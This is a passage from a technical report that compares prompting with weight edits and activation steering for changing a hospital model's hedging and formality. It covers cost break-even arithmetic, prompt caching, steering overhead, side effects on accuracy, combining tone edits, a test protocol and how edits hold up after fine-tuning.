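requests. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, charged $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol, the middle of its three GPT-6 models by price. At that rate, a 150-token instruction costs $0.0003 per request. If the edit costs $2,000 more to develop than the prompt, the hospital recovers the money after about 6.7 million requests. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, which it has recently processed and can reuse. If the whole instruction qualifies, the break-even point rises to about 67 million.

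The $2,000 is an assumed cost, equal to 20 extra hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The table shows how many requests the edit needs under other assumptions.

| Extra cost of the edit | GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 | GPT-6 Sol, cached, $0.20 | GPT-6 Sol, $2 | GPT-6 Astra, $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 33 million | 17 million | 1.7 million | 330,000 |
| $2,000 | 133 million | 67 million | 6.7 million | 1.3 million |
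| $20,000 | 1.3 billion | 667 million | 67 million | 13 million |

A hospital that handles 10,000 requests a day would need almost two years to recover $2,000 at the full GPT-6 Sol price, and about 18 years at the cached price. A consumer service that handles ten million requests a day would need less than a day at the full price, and about a week at the cached price.

The hospital can't edit a GPT-6 model, so these prices only stand in for its real costs. If it runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, it pays for the hardware whether or not the model is busy. Processing 150 more tokens then costs almost nothing until the hospital runs short of capacity, and an edit that saves those tokens may never save as much money as it cost to make.

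Answer length can easily affect cost more than the instruction does. GPT-6 Sol's output tokens cost $10 per million, five times as much as its input tokens, so 30 output tokens cost the same as the instruction. If the edited model's answers average 30 tokens longer than the prompted model's, removing the instruction saves nothing. An edit might pay for itself quickly if it shortens answers more than a prompt can. Steer2Edit cut Qwen3-4B's reasoning on competition mathematics by about 2,600 tokens per problem. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, that would save 2.6 cents, nearly 90 times the cost of the instruction. But a prompt asking for brief reasoning might achieve some of the same saving, in which case the edit's advantage is only the difference.

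### How prompt caching works

When a model reads a token, its attention heads compute vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use. With prompt caching, the provider saves these vectors for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with exactly the same text. The model then only processes the text after that shared beginning.

The discount is harder to get than the table suggests. According to OpenAI's caching guide, prompts for GPT-5.6 and later models must have at least 1,024 tokens to be cached, so a 150-token instruction is too short by itself. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists minimums from 512 to 4,096 tokens for different Claude models. The hospital can reach these minimums only if the instruction is part of a longer fixed text, such as its treatment protocols. That text has to come before anything that changes, because a timestamp or patient's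 name near the top would prevent anything after it from matching the cache.

Saving the text also costs more than simply processing it. On recent OpenAI models, the first request pays 1.25 times the normal input price for a cache that lasts at least 30 minutes. Later requests typically pay a tenth. Over ten requests, the average is therefore

$$\frac{1.25 + 9 \times 0.1}{10} = 0.215$$

times the normal price. With ten requests per saved copy, the break-even point for a $2,000 edit is about 31 million requests. It approaches 67 million only when many requests reuse each copy. Some of OpenAI's newer models charge a twentieth for reuse, which would raise the limit to 133 million at the same base price. Anthropic also charges a tenth for reuse, but its standard cache lasts only five minutes after the last use, so a quiet hospital ward might often have to pay for a new copy.

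If the hospital has nothing to add to its 150 tokens except padding, a longer prompt can, surprisingly, cost less. According to a formula in OpenAI's guide, extending a short prompt to the 1,024-token minimum saves money when its original length exceeds

$$102.4 + \frac{1177.6}{N}$$

tokens, where $N$ is the number of requests that share one saved copy. For 150 tokens, this happens from 25 requests upward. However many requests share the copy, the hospital still pays for the equivalent of at least 102 full-price tokens per request, so padding saves at most about a third. It would raise the break-even point from 6.7 million requests to no more than 9.8 million. The added text could at least be useful, for example several model answers that hedge in the right places.

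The discount can also depend on where the developer puts the instruction. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI places text from a request's top-level "instructions" field after the user's input and charges full price for it every time. To get the discount, the developer has to put the instruction in a message at the start of the input instead.

Falling token prices make edits harder to justify. When OpenAI introduced caching for GPT-4o, the discount was 50%, compared with 90% or 95% now. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July, to 20 cents per million input tokens. An edit planned before the cut would have needed about five times as many requests to break even after it. Edits may become cheaper too, especially if agents take over more of the search, but the time people spend labelling and checking answers is unlikely to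 fall as fast.

### Serving another version of the model

An edited model adds no serving cost if it replaces the original everywhere. Kasliwal and colleagues claim that the one-time cost of their edits "amortizes within days at production scale", but their main text gives neither the cost nor the amount of traffic. If an edit cost $2,000 and saved $0.0003 per request, a service would have to average about 11 requests a second to recover the cost in a week. They were also comparing their edits with activation steering, which can cost more per request than a short prompt.

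The costs change if some users need the original model. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Storing a second copy on disk is cheap, but keeping it ready in a graphics processor's memory is not. If the second version adds a monthly cost $H$ and the hospital sends it $n$ requests a month, the edit pays for itself after

$$\frac{E - P}{nc - H}$$

months, and it never does so if $nc$ is less than or equal to $H$. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the extra hardware costs $1,000 a month. The hospital would need 3.3 million requests a month just to cover that. At 5 million a month, it would recover the $2,000 in four months, after 20 million requests instead of 6.7 million.

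Commercial prices for customised models show how large this cost can be. When GPT-4o was current, OpenAI charged 50% more for a fine-tuned GPT-4o than for the standard model, and twice as much for a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini as for the standard mini. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens cost $0.0055 on standard GPT-4o and $0.00825 on a fine-tuned one. The difference of $0.00275 was about seven times the price of a 150-token instruction, so a customer who fine-tuned only to avoid sending that instruction would have lost money on every request.

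### The overhead of steering

Activation steering doesn't need a second copy of the weights, but the software has to intervene while the model runs. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* for four methods that increase a model's attention to marked parts of a prompt. They ran Qwen3-8B-Base on one GPU with 100 prompts averaging 4,362 tokens.

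| Method | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory with ten prompts at once (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 | 27.6 |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 |
| SPA | 5.87 | – |

The methods differ in speed and memory use mostly because of how well they work with fast software. PASTA changes the attention weights after the model has computed them, so it has to store the full table of weights between every pair of tokens. Fast attention software saves time and memory by never storing that table, so PASTA can't use it. SEKA can, because it changes the keys before the model computes the weights. AdaSEKA does the same but chooses a different combination of changes for each prompt. SPA is the slowest because it can't process several prompts together.

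None of these methods changes tone. Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream is simpler than any of them, so a steering vector for hedging should need about as little extra computation as SEKA if the software supports it. But SEKA still added about 5% to the running time, while a 150-token instruction would have made these prompts only 3.4% longer. Steering therefore has no obvious computational advantage over a short prompt. A method that first measures something about each request, as Ji and colleagues did with their ten sampled answers, would need more computation.

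### What can change the result

Long prompts make an edit more attractive. Sixteen worked examples of 300 tokens each add 4,800 tokens to every request, or just under one cent at GPT-6 Sol's price. An edit that replaced them would recover $2,000 after about 208,000 requests, or 2.1 million with the full caching discount. It would also free 4,800 tokens of context for patient notes. In a conversation, the model may process the examples again on every turn, so ten turns count as ten requests. But the edit saves all of this only if it replaces the whole prompt. If the prompt also explains which drugs the hospital stocks, an edit for hedging can replace only part of it.

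Prompting is usually the better choice when one model serves several groups. If cardiology wants blunt answers and the patient helpline wants cautious ones, each can have its own prompt. With edits, each combination of settings needs its own version of the model, so three independent on/off settings need eight versions. Merging edits reduces that number only where everyone wants the same combination, and it can require another round of tuning. Kasliwal and colleagues report that merged refusal edits stayed within about 2 percentage points of the separate ones on Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller loss than on Gemma 3 4B. Editing is better suited to a company that sells one edited model to a thousand hospitals, because it can spread the development cost over all their requests.

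Prompting is also the better choice when the desired behaviour changes often. Any staff member can reword an instruction in minutes, whereas a new definition of "needless hedge" may require new labels and another search. If the hospital revises its definition every three months, each $2,000 edit must pay for itself in that time, which takes about 74,000 requests a day at a saving of $0.0003 per request. If the hospital only wants a little more or less of the same behaviour, the change costs less because the engineer can rescale the existing edit. Retraining the model adds to the edit's cost because the edit needs further checks.

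Prompts on commercial models also need upkeep. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. Previews may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI may retire any model sooner for safety or legal reasons. Each time its model was retired, the hospital would have to test its prompt on a replacement, whereas it can keep an open-weight model, edited or not, for as long as it likes.

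### Closed models and their settings

The hospital can't edit a closed model at any price, but customers used to be able to change one indirectly through fine-tuning. They sent examples, and the provider trained a custom version without showing them its weights. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and active customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models.

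In practice, the choice may be between an edited open model and a prompted closed one. If the closed model gives better medical answers, that will matter far more to the hospital than saving $0.0003 per request.

Providers also offer settings, at least some of which work by changing the instructions. OpenAI places a hidden message with its own instructions before the developer's text, and warns that changing the reasoning-effort setting can change those instructions. On models before GPT-5.6, the minimum length for caching also depends on the verbosity setting, which is closer to a style control than reasoning effort is. Verbosity may change the length of the hidden message, which would explain this, but OpenAI doesn't give that as the reason. Anthropic states that turning web search or citations on or off modifies the system prompt.

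Switching citations on or off in Anthropic's models evidently doesn't swap in a differently edited model. The models read descriptions of the available tools first, then the system prompt, then the conversation. Changing the setting invalidates the cache from the system prompt onward, but the saved vectors for the tools stay valid. Those vectors depend on the model's weights, so they would have to be recomputed if the weights changed.

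Reasoning effort, verbosity and citations aren't tone, so they are only indirect evidence of how a company would build a menu of tones. But instructions would be the natural choice for tone too, because millions of users could choose different tones while sharing one set of weights. An edit for each tone would require a separate version of the model.

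## Testing how predictable the change is

The savings from an edit are of little use if the edited model behaves differently on the ward than it did in testing. The hospital mostly needs to know four things: whether a stronger edit has a stronger effect, whether the effect holds on new questions, what else changes, and whether an engineer can forecast any of this before running the edited model. Most of the evidence comes from activation steering, which is easier to vary than a stored edit.

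### Strength and the control window

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studied the simplest case, a push along one neuron's direction, and worked out when the behaviour changes before the text falls apart. The push adds $t$ copies of the neuron's direction $v$ to the residual stream $r$. Later layers rescale the stream to a standard size before reading it, so its length hardly matters to them. What matters is how far it has turned toward $v$. The two usually start almost at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between the pushed stream and $v$ is

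$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}, \qquad g = \frac{t\,\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert},$$

where $g$ is the length of the push relative to the stream. A push half as long as the stream gives a cosine of 0.45, and one of equal length gives 0.71.

At some cosine, the trigger, the behaviour changes. At another, the ceiling, the text collapses into repetition or nonsense. The intervention works only if

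$$\cos\theta_{\text{trigger}} < \cos\theta_{\text{ceiling}},$$

and the range between the two is the control window.

One neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B makes the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add. The model switches from adding to multiplying at a cosine of about 0.3, and its output starts to break down at about 0.75, near a ceiling of 0.84. The push can therefore be about 0.3 to 1.5 times the length of the stream, which leaves a comfortable margin. Gemma 3 4B's text collapses at a cosine of about 0.30, so a behaviour with the same threshold would have no usable range.

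Liu concedes that the inequality is close to a definition. The testable claim is that an engineer can know both thresholds in advance. The ceiling comes from the weights and one ordinary run of the model, but the trigger is only an estimate based on the type of behaviour. Liu predicted whether a window existed for 15 neurons not used to develop the theory, all related to safety rather than arithmetic or language. Eleven predictions were right, but predicting a window for every neuron would have got 10 right. Someone with a two-thirds chance of being right on each neuron would get 11 or more right about 40% of the time, so this is very weak evidence.

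The predicted ceilings were more useful. They differed from the measured ones by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 outside the last fifth of the layers. One of the wrong verdicts shows that a test at a single strength can't rule out a window. Liu had predicted no window for a neuron because such a test had ruined the text, but a sweep of strengths found one.

Formality has no sharp switch like the one from adding to multiplying, so the hospital would have to choose its own trigger, perhaps a rise of one point in the graded rating. Ordinary edits also use much smaller pushes. If a neuron's contribution is 2% as long as the stream, doubling the neuron's direction raises that to 4%. The direction would have to be multiplied by about 16 to reach a cosine of 0.3. Doubling one such neuron is therefore unlikely to collapse the text, but it is also unlikely to change the behaviour by itself.

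A search that uses simple gradients could also miss the arithmetic neuron. A simple gradient ranked it last among 61 candidates, because a tiny push along its direction has almost no immediate effect on the answer. Liu doesn't extend this criticism to integrated gradients, which EAP-IG uses.

### New questions and new wordings

Even a well-chosen steering strength can work on one question and fail on another. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause using 36 sets of two-option questions about Llama 2 7B Chat's behaviour and personality. Earlier researchers had found that steering this model worked well for some behaviours and poorly for others. Even where the average effect was positive, some answers shifted in the wrong direction.

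Two measurements of the training examples helped to predict which behaviours would steer reliably. The first is how well the examples agree on a direction. Each pair of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, gives a difference $\delta_i$ between two sets of activations. The steering vector $v$ is the average difference, and the agreement is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\delta_i, v).$$

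If an engineer first scales every difference to length 1, $A$ equals the length of $v$. $A$ is 1 when all the pairs point the same way. For $N$ unrelated directions it is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.08 for 150 pairs, so a score of 0.1 would mean that the examples have almost nothing in common. This could easily happen with hedging if some pairs differ by the word "may" and others by a paragraph telling the patient to see a doctor. The engineer could then build a separate edit for each kind of hedging.

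The second measurement is how cleanly the two groups of examples separate along the steering direction. A standard measure of separation is

$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}},$$

which divides the distance between the groups' averages by their typical spread. If both groups follow a bell curve and $d'$ is 3, a cut-off halfway between the averages misclassifies about 7% of the examples. If $d'$ is 1, it misclassifies about 31%.

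Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence comes from short choices in one older model, so the conclusion may not hold for paragraphs. But both measurements use only activations the engineer has already collected, so they take little extra work, and a bad score is a reason to stop before building an edit.

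Braun also tried seven types of training prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. If a hedging vector is unreliable, rewording the prompts used to create it will probably not fix it.

The effect of prompting also depends on how someone writes the prompt, as the jailbreak and bad-advice experiments showed. But those experiments compared quite different prompts rather than small rewordings of one prompt, and neither model is current. They don't show how much the effect of the hospital's instruction would change if someone replaced "qualify" with "hedge".

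Sensitivity to wording is mainly a problem while staff are choosing or revising the instruction, because they can keep the wording fixed afterwards. Variation between questions remains, and it is the fairer basis for comparing a prompt with an edit, since both will be used on questions that nobody tested.

An engineer can also select components for their reliability. The WASD search of Yu and colleagues keeps neurons that preserve the output when the prompt changes. On factual sentences, its sets preserved the next word 92.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for the ten neurons that contributed most. On sentiment questions, adding a neutral opening to the prompt changed the chosen set by an average of 0.05, on a scale from 0 (identical sets) to 1 (no overlap), compared with 0.17 for the three largest contributors. A search for hedging heads could copy this by requiring every chosen head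 to work on several phrasings of each question.

### Side effects

In 2024, Anthropic researchers steered features in Claude 3 Sonnet to reduce social bias. They found that steering also affected other behaviour unpredictably, and that extreme steering strengths made the text less coherent.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the damage caused by Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain-language request into a set of SAE features and strengths. They asked for 14 styles, such as "professional and formal" and "concise and direct", while two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for style and coherence out of 5.

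| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |
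| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0 |

Auto Steer lowered the 8B model's accuracy by 18 points and the 70B model's by 12. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. That conclusion is fair for the 8B model, but the prompt raised the 70B model's style score by only 0.02, so it isn't surprising that it did no harm there. Some of Auto Steer's errors may also be formatting failures, because an answer without the required tag counted as wrong.

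The average combines very different losses in accuracy. With Auto Steer, the 8B model got 60.8% right when asked to be concise, but 32.2% when asked to be humorous and 24.7% when asked to be educational. Style scores clustered at 1 and 5, so steering tended to work completely or not at all on a given answer. The experiment is a weak test of formality, because unsteered answers to academic questions already scored 4.9 for professional style.

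Sprejer and colleagues describe the trade-off as fundamental, but results from one tool can't establish that. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports MMLU changes of less than 0.2 points in two Llama models after training a small steering adjustment to their attention layers. But a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that steering did no damage, because in the persona experiments described earlier, the score barely moved even when Qwen's writing became incoherent. Sprejer and colleagues may have found more damage because they made the models write out their reasoning. Responses with a coherence score near 1 were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those with a score of 5.

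Stable averages can also hide changes to individual answers. In *CorrSteer* (2025), SAE steering moved Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score only slightly, from 61.4% to between 61.5% and 61.7%. But the reported counts for one version of the method appear to mean that 118 answers got worse and 124 got better.

Steering fewer tokens can limit the damage. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors that act only on the first two and last two tokens of a prompt, much like Prefix Steering. They used AxBench's concepts and tested school mathematics with a shortened version of GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

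| Model | Unsteered | Prompt | Every token steered | Four prompt tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0 | 61.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 78.2 |

Steering every token left the models almost unable to do arithmetic. Steering four tokens did much less damage but still lowered their scores by 19 to 29 points. Part of the loss comes from the task, since bringing an unrelated concept into a calculation interferes with the arithmetic even when a prompt asks for it. A request for formal wording should interfere less.

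Acting only on the prompt also has a drawback. On AxBench's overall measure, steering four tokens scored lower than steering every token on the two Gemma models but higher on Qwen, and prompting scored highest on all three. The mathematics prompts were about 1,000 tokens long. Hospital notes can easily be that long, so short test questions would be misleading.

Before testing any answers, an engineer can check how many tokens a stored edit will affect by recording how active the edited neurons are on arithmetic, drug names and ordinary conversation.

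### Forecasting side effects

Activity shows where an edit will act, but not what it will do there. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to forecast the effects of 300 SAE features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measured two things. One was stability, or how consistently the feature changed the scores of the possible next tokens:

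$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta\ell_i, \overline{\Delta\ell})\right|.$$

Here $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in those scores on passage $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change. A value of 1 means the changes on all the passages lie along the same line. Because the formula ignores signs, a feature could score well while promoting a word on one passage and suppressing it on another. The version that keeps the sign is therefore better for testing a hedging edit.

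The other measurement, collateral change, is the number of features in a later layer that moved noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the next-token scores. Duan then predicted both measurements from facts available without steering, such as how many other features point in similar directions and how often they are active together.

These predictions were better than those based only on how often or how strongly a feature was active. In GPT-2 small, using them to choose features for new passages gave more stable features and less collateral change. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced collateral change but did not improve stability. In Pythia-70M, it reliably improved only stability, and in Gemma-2-2B it helped only partly, by reducing collateral change. The most informative predictor also differed between models.

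The hospital would therefore need to fit the forecast to its own model, using training data collected by steering a few hundred other features. That is worthwhile for someone choosing among thousands of features, but not for someone with ten candidate heads, who could test all ten. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers a simpler filter, which separates features that mainly respond to the input from those that affect the output. It would at least keep an engineer from editing a feature that only detects caution in the question.

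None of these forecasts covers tone. A feature can have a small, consistent effect on the next token and still make a whole answer sound curt.

### Combining hedging and formality edits

The hospital wants less hedging and more formality, and two edits that work separately may interfere. Suppose $\hat v_1$ points toward direct wording and $\hat v_2$ toward formal wording, both with length 1, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Adding $\alpha_1 \hat v_1 + \alpha_2 \hat v_2$ to the residual stream moves it along the first direction by

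$$\alpha_1 + c\,\alpha_2.$$

If $c$ is −0.45 and both strengths are 1, the pushes toward direct wording and formality are each only 0.55. Restoring both pushes to 1 takes strengths of about 1.8, which brings the text closer to collapse. If $c$ is positive, the two edits reinforce each other and may overshoot.

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured such angles for five tones. In one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, they found a cosine of −0.45 between concise and expert, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. Two of their tones are close to the hospital's aims. The hospital wants fewer hedges and qualifications, which define their "cautious" tone, and less of the stiff, formal writing that they contrast with "casual".

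Their method, ORBIT, rotates the activation instead of adding to it. For each token, it checks which of the requested tones the activation points away from. It then turns the part of the activation that concerns the requested tones toward the missing ones, without changing that part's length. The part at right angles to the tones doesn't change.

The rotation can still remove one tone while correcting another. In a simplified case with two directions at right angles, a token scores −3 for directness and +1 for formality. Only directness needs correcting, but the rotation turns the token's whole component in the plane of the two directions, which has length 3.16, toward directness. The new scores are 3.16 for directness and 0 for formality.

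The table gives the share of requested tones that improved, in percent, averaged over all the combinations of the five tones.

| Model and method | One tone | Two tones | Three tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, vectors added | 95 | 49 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ORBIT | 97 | 55 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, vectors added | 97 | 56 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ORBIT | 100 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vectors added | 93 | 47 | 40 |
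| Llama 3.1 8B, ORBIT | 97 | 53 | 39 |

Both methods nearly always improved a single tone, but with two tones they succeeded only about half to two-thirds of the time. ORBIT's advantage is small compared with that drop. Elsewhere, Ghasemi and colleagues report 89% rather than 100% for ORBIT on single tones in Qwen, so these figures are approximate.

There may be no good steering strength for two traits at once. The next results are averages over pairs drawn from deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy in Qwen2.5 7B. Trait scores run from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100.

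| Strength | Vectors added: trait | Vectors added: coherence | ORBIT: trait | ORBIT: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.15 | 92.5 | 2.78 | 85.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 90.1 | 2.99 | 85.5 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 45.8 | 3.51 | 82.2 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 6.0 | 4.12 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.0 | 4.07 | 30.5 |

Added vectors never raised the traits much before the text collapsed, which in Liu's terms is a closed window. ORBIT was usable up to a strength of about 1. Its strength refers to an extra push after the rotation, so the two methods' strengths aren't equivalent.

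Ghasemi and colleagues tested something close to the reverse of a formality edit. They asked Llama 3.2 3B to be more casual and less expert, where "expert" includes a formal academic register. The casual score rose from 1.5 to 8.2, and the expert score fell from 7.3 to 1.4, while coherence dropped from 95 to 84. Those two requests support each other, whereas requests for formal text and few hedges may conflict, since formal writing often hedges.

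Rank-one weight edits also overlap, but only on some inputs. If two edits to the same component have output directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length 1, with cosine $c$, their combined effect along $u_1$ is

$$\lambda_1 (k_1^{\top} x) + c\,\lambda_2 (k_2^{\top} x).$$

The second term is zero whenever the input $x$ doesn't match $k_2$, so two edits with opposing outputs can coexist if different inputs trigger them. An engineer can calculate this term from recorded activations before combining the edits, but the calculation doesn't include what later layers do with the result.

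The finished text still needs a direct check. Suppose the original model writes 4 hedges per 100 words, the hedging edit cuts that to 2, and the formality edit raises it to 5. If the effects added up, the two edits together would give 3. A measured value of 4.5 would mean the formality edit had brought back most of the hedges.

### A test protocol

The same tests should cover the edited model, the best prompt and the original model.

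| Test | What to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A quarter, half, one, two and four times the chosen strength | Hedging, formality and coherence at each strength |
| Unseen topics | Questions from two departments left out of the search and tuning, both short and with long patient notes | The share of answers that improve, stay the same and get worse |
| Abilities | Dosage calculations with written working, medical questions and precise formatting instructions | Answers that change from right to wrong, as well as the average |
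| Neighbouring traits | Ordinary questions, including some from worried patients | Politeness, warmth, length and refusals |

The engineer can fit a straight line to the behaviour scores from the strength sweep and report its slope. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) uses this measure to compare layers. The individual points also matter, since a line can hide a sudden jump or a collapse. For the prompt, the mild to strong wordings described earlier serve as the sweep.

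Comparing two edits at the same numerical strength would be meaningless, because a strength of 1 can change the model's output slightly with one edit and greatly with the other. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares steering methods when they have changed the model's output probabilities by the same amount. For two hedging edits, the engineer could adjust the strengths until the average shift in probabilities matched, then check which edit had a larger share of its shift on hedges.

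Politeness and length each need their own rating. A model that stops hedging can become brusque, and formal text can seem cold to a frightened patient. An edit can also change length in the wrong direction. In one of Ghasemi and colleagues' comparisons, a trained steering method aimed partly at shorter answers raised the verbosity score from 2.71 to 2.89 out of 4.

The judge should rate one trait at a time. In Ghasemi and colleagues' results, the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.86 across the five tones when the judge rated one tone per answer, 4.98 when it rated two and 5.16 when it rated three. Each tone appeared equally often in all three averages, so the averages should have been about the same. Rating several traits together probably inflated the scores. A second judge from another company is also worth adding. In the same work, trait scores from GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated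 at 0.78. This is good agreement, but the two judges could still disagree about a small effect.

Before running each test, the engineer should write down a forecast, such as "hedges fall by a third, length stays within 5%, politeness doesn't change". The forecasts can then be compared with a simple baseline, such as predicting that only hedging will change, just as Liu's predictions were compared with the score of 10. If the edit was built from components that the engineer claims to understand, the engineer's forecasts should be more accurate than the baseline.

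Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes more test questions than measuring an average. If an edit removes no necessary warnings in 300 test answers, the true rate of removal could still be as high as about 1%. At a hospital that handles 10,000 requests a day, that would affect about 100 answers daily.

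## Testing whether the edit lasts

Even a thorough test shows only how the model behaved when it was tested. The hospital may later train it on discharge letters, compress it to fit smaller hardware, add a second edit or switch to a newer model. A long conversation or a user's request for the opposite behavior can also weaken the edit's effect. All six can affect a prompt too, but in different ways, because a prompt isn't part of the weights.

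### Brief answers after further training

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* by Glass, Tucker and colleagues is the closest test of a style edit. They edited five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to give shorter answers, trained the edited models further, and measured the answers again.

To find a direction for brevity, they compared activations on prompts with and without the instruction "Give a very brief summary response, without preamble." They then changed the weights to amplify what the attention heads and MLPs already wrote along that direction. They chose the strength for each layer with an automatic search of 200 trials, because amplifying every layer equally had ruined the text. The edit acts on every head and neuron in many layers, so it is only indirect evidence about an edit to ten heads, which could last longer or wear off sooner.

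Glass and colleagues trained separate copies of each edited model in two ways, both of which could change every weight. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate 262,144 answers from OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model wrote its own answers, a second model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

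The share of the edit's effect that remained, its preservation, is

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{trained}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{edited}}},$$

where $L$ is the average answer length and "trained" refers to the edited model after further training. For Llama 3.1 8B after RLHF, this is $(169.8 - 77.4)/(169.8 - 85.1) = 1.09$. A value above 1 means that the answers became even shorter than the edit had made them, and a value below 0 means that they became longer than the original model's.

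| Model | Original (tokens) | Edited | After SFT | $P$, SFT | After RLHF | $P$, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
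| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

After SFT, the three Llama models kept the whole effect, SOLAR lost all of it, and Qwen lost most of it, so the average preservation of 0.73 doesn't describe any of the five models well. Qwen's answers were so short to begin with that its loss came to only 10 tokens. An engineer who had tested only the Llama models would have wrongly expected the edit to last in SOLAR.

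Further training can also change answer length by itself, and the formula doesn't account for this. When Glass and colleagues gave the unedited models the same RLHF training, their answers shortened from 107.8 tokens to 95.9. The edited models' answers were 36.5 tokens shorter than the unedited models' after RLHF, compared with 47.1 tokens before. Measuring each edited model against its trained but unedited counterpart gives an average preservation of 0.86 instead of 1.03, and only 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the effect still survived. There is no such control for brevity after SFT, so the scores of 1.18 and 1.22 may partly reflect shorter answers caused by training on OpenOrca.

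Every test prompt also included the instruction to be brief. The edit kept adding to the effect of that instruction, but the results don't show whether the models would stay brief without it. A hospital that wants to drop its instruction would have to test the edit without it.

The results also don't show that RLHF is less likely than SFT to damage an edit. The RLHF runs used a tenth of the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and fewer than half as many steps. The training data also differed, and Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of training directly.

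Their other edit, which concerned refusal, had an average preservation of 0.31 after SFT and 0.98 after RLHF. They attribute the loss under SFT to training data that opposed the edit. They estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, which would be around 260 examples, while little in the data discourages brief answers. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of opposing examples. It also doesn't explain why the same data removed the brevity edit's effect in SOLAR but left it intact in Llama.

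If a few hundred opposing examples can undo most of an edit's effect, thousands of discharge letters full of "may" and "possibly" could easily do the same to an edit that reduces hedging. The hospital could remove the needless hedges from the letters before training on them, but it would be simpler to apply the edit after training.

### How the behaviour returned without the edit being undone

An obvious explanation for the losses is that training put the edited weights back where they were. Glass and colleagues checked this by comparing the edit's weight change $E$ with the change $U$ that later training made:

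$$\text{reversal} = -\frac{\langle U, E \rangle}{\lVert E \rVert^2}.$$

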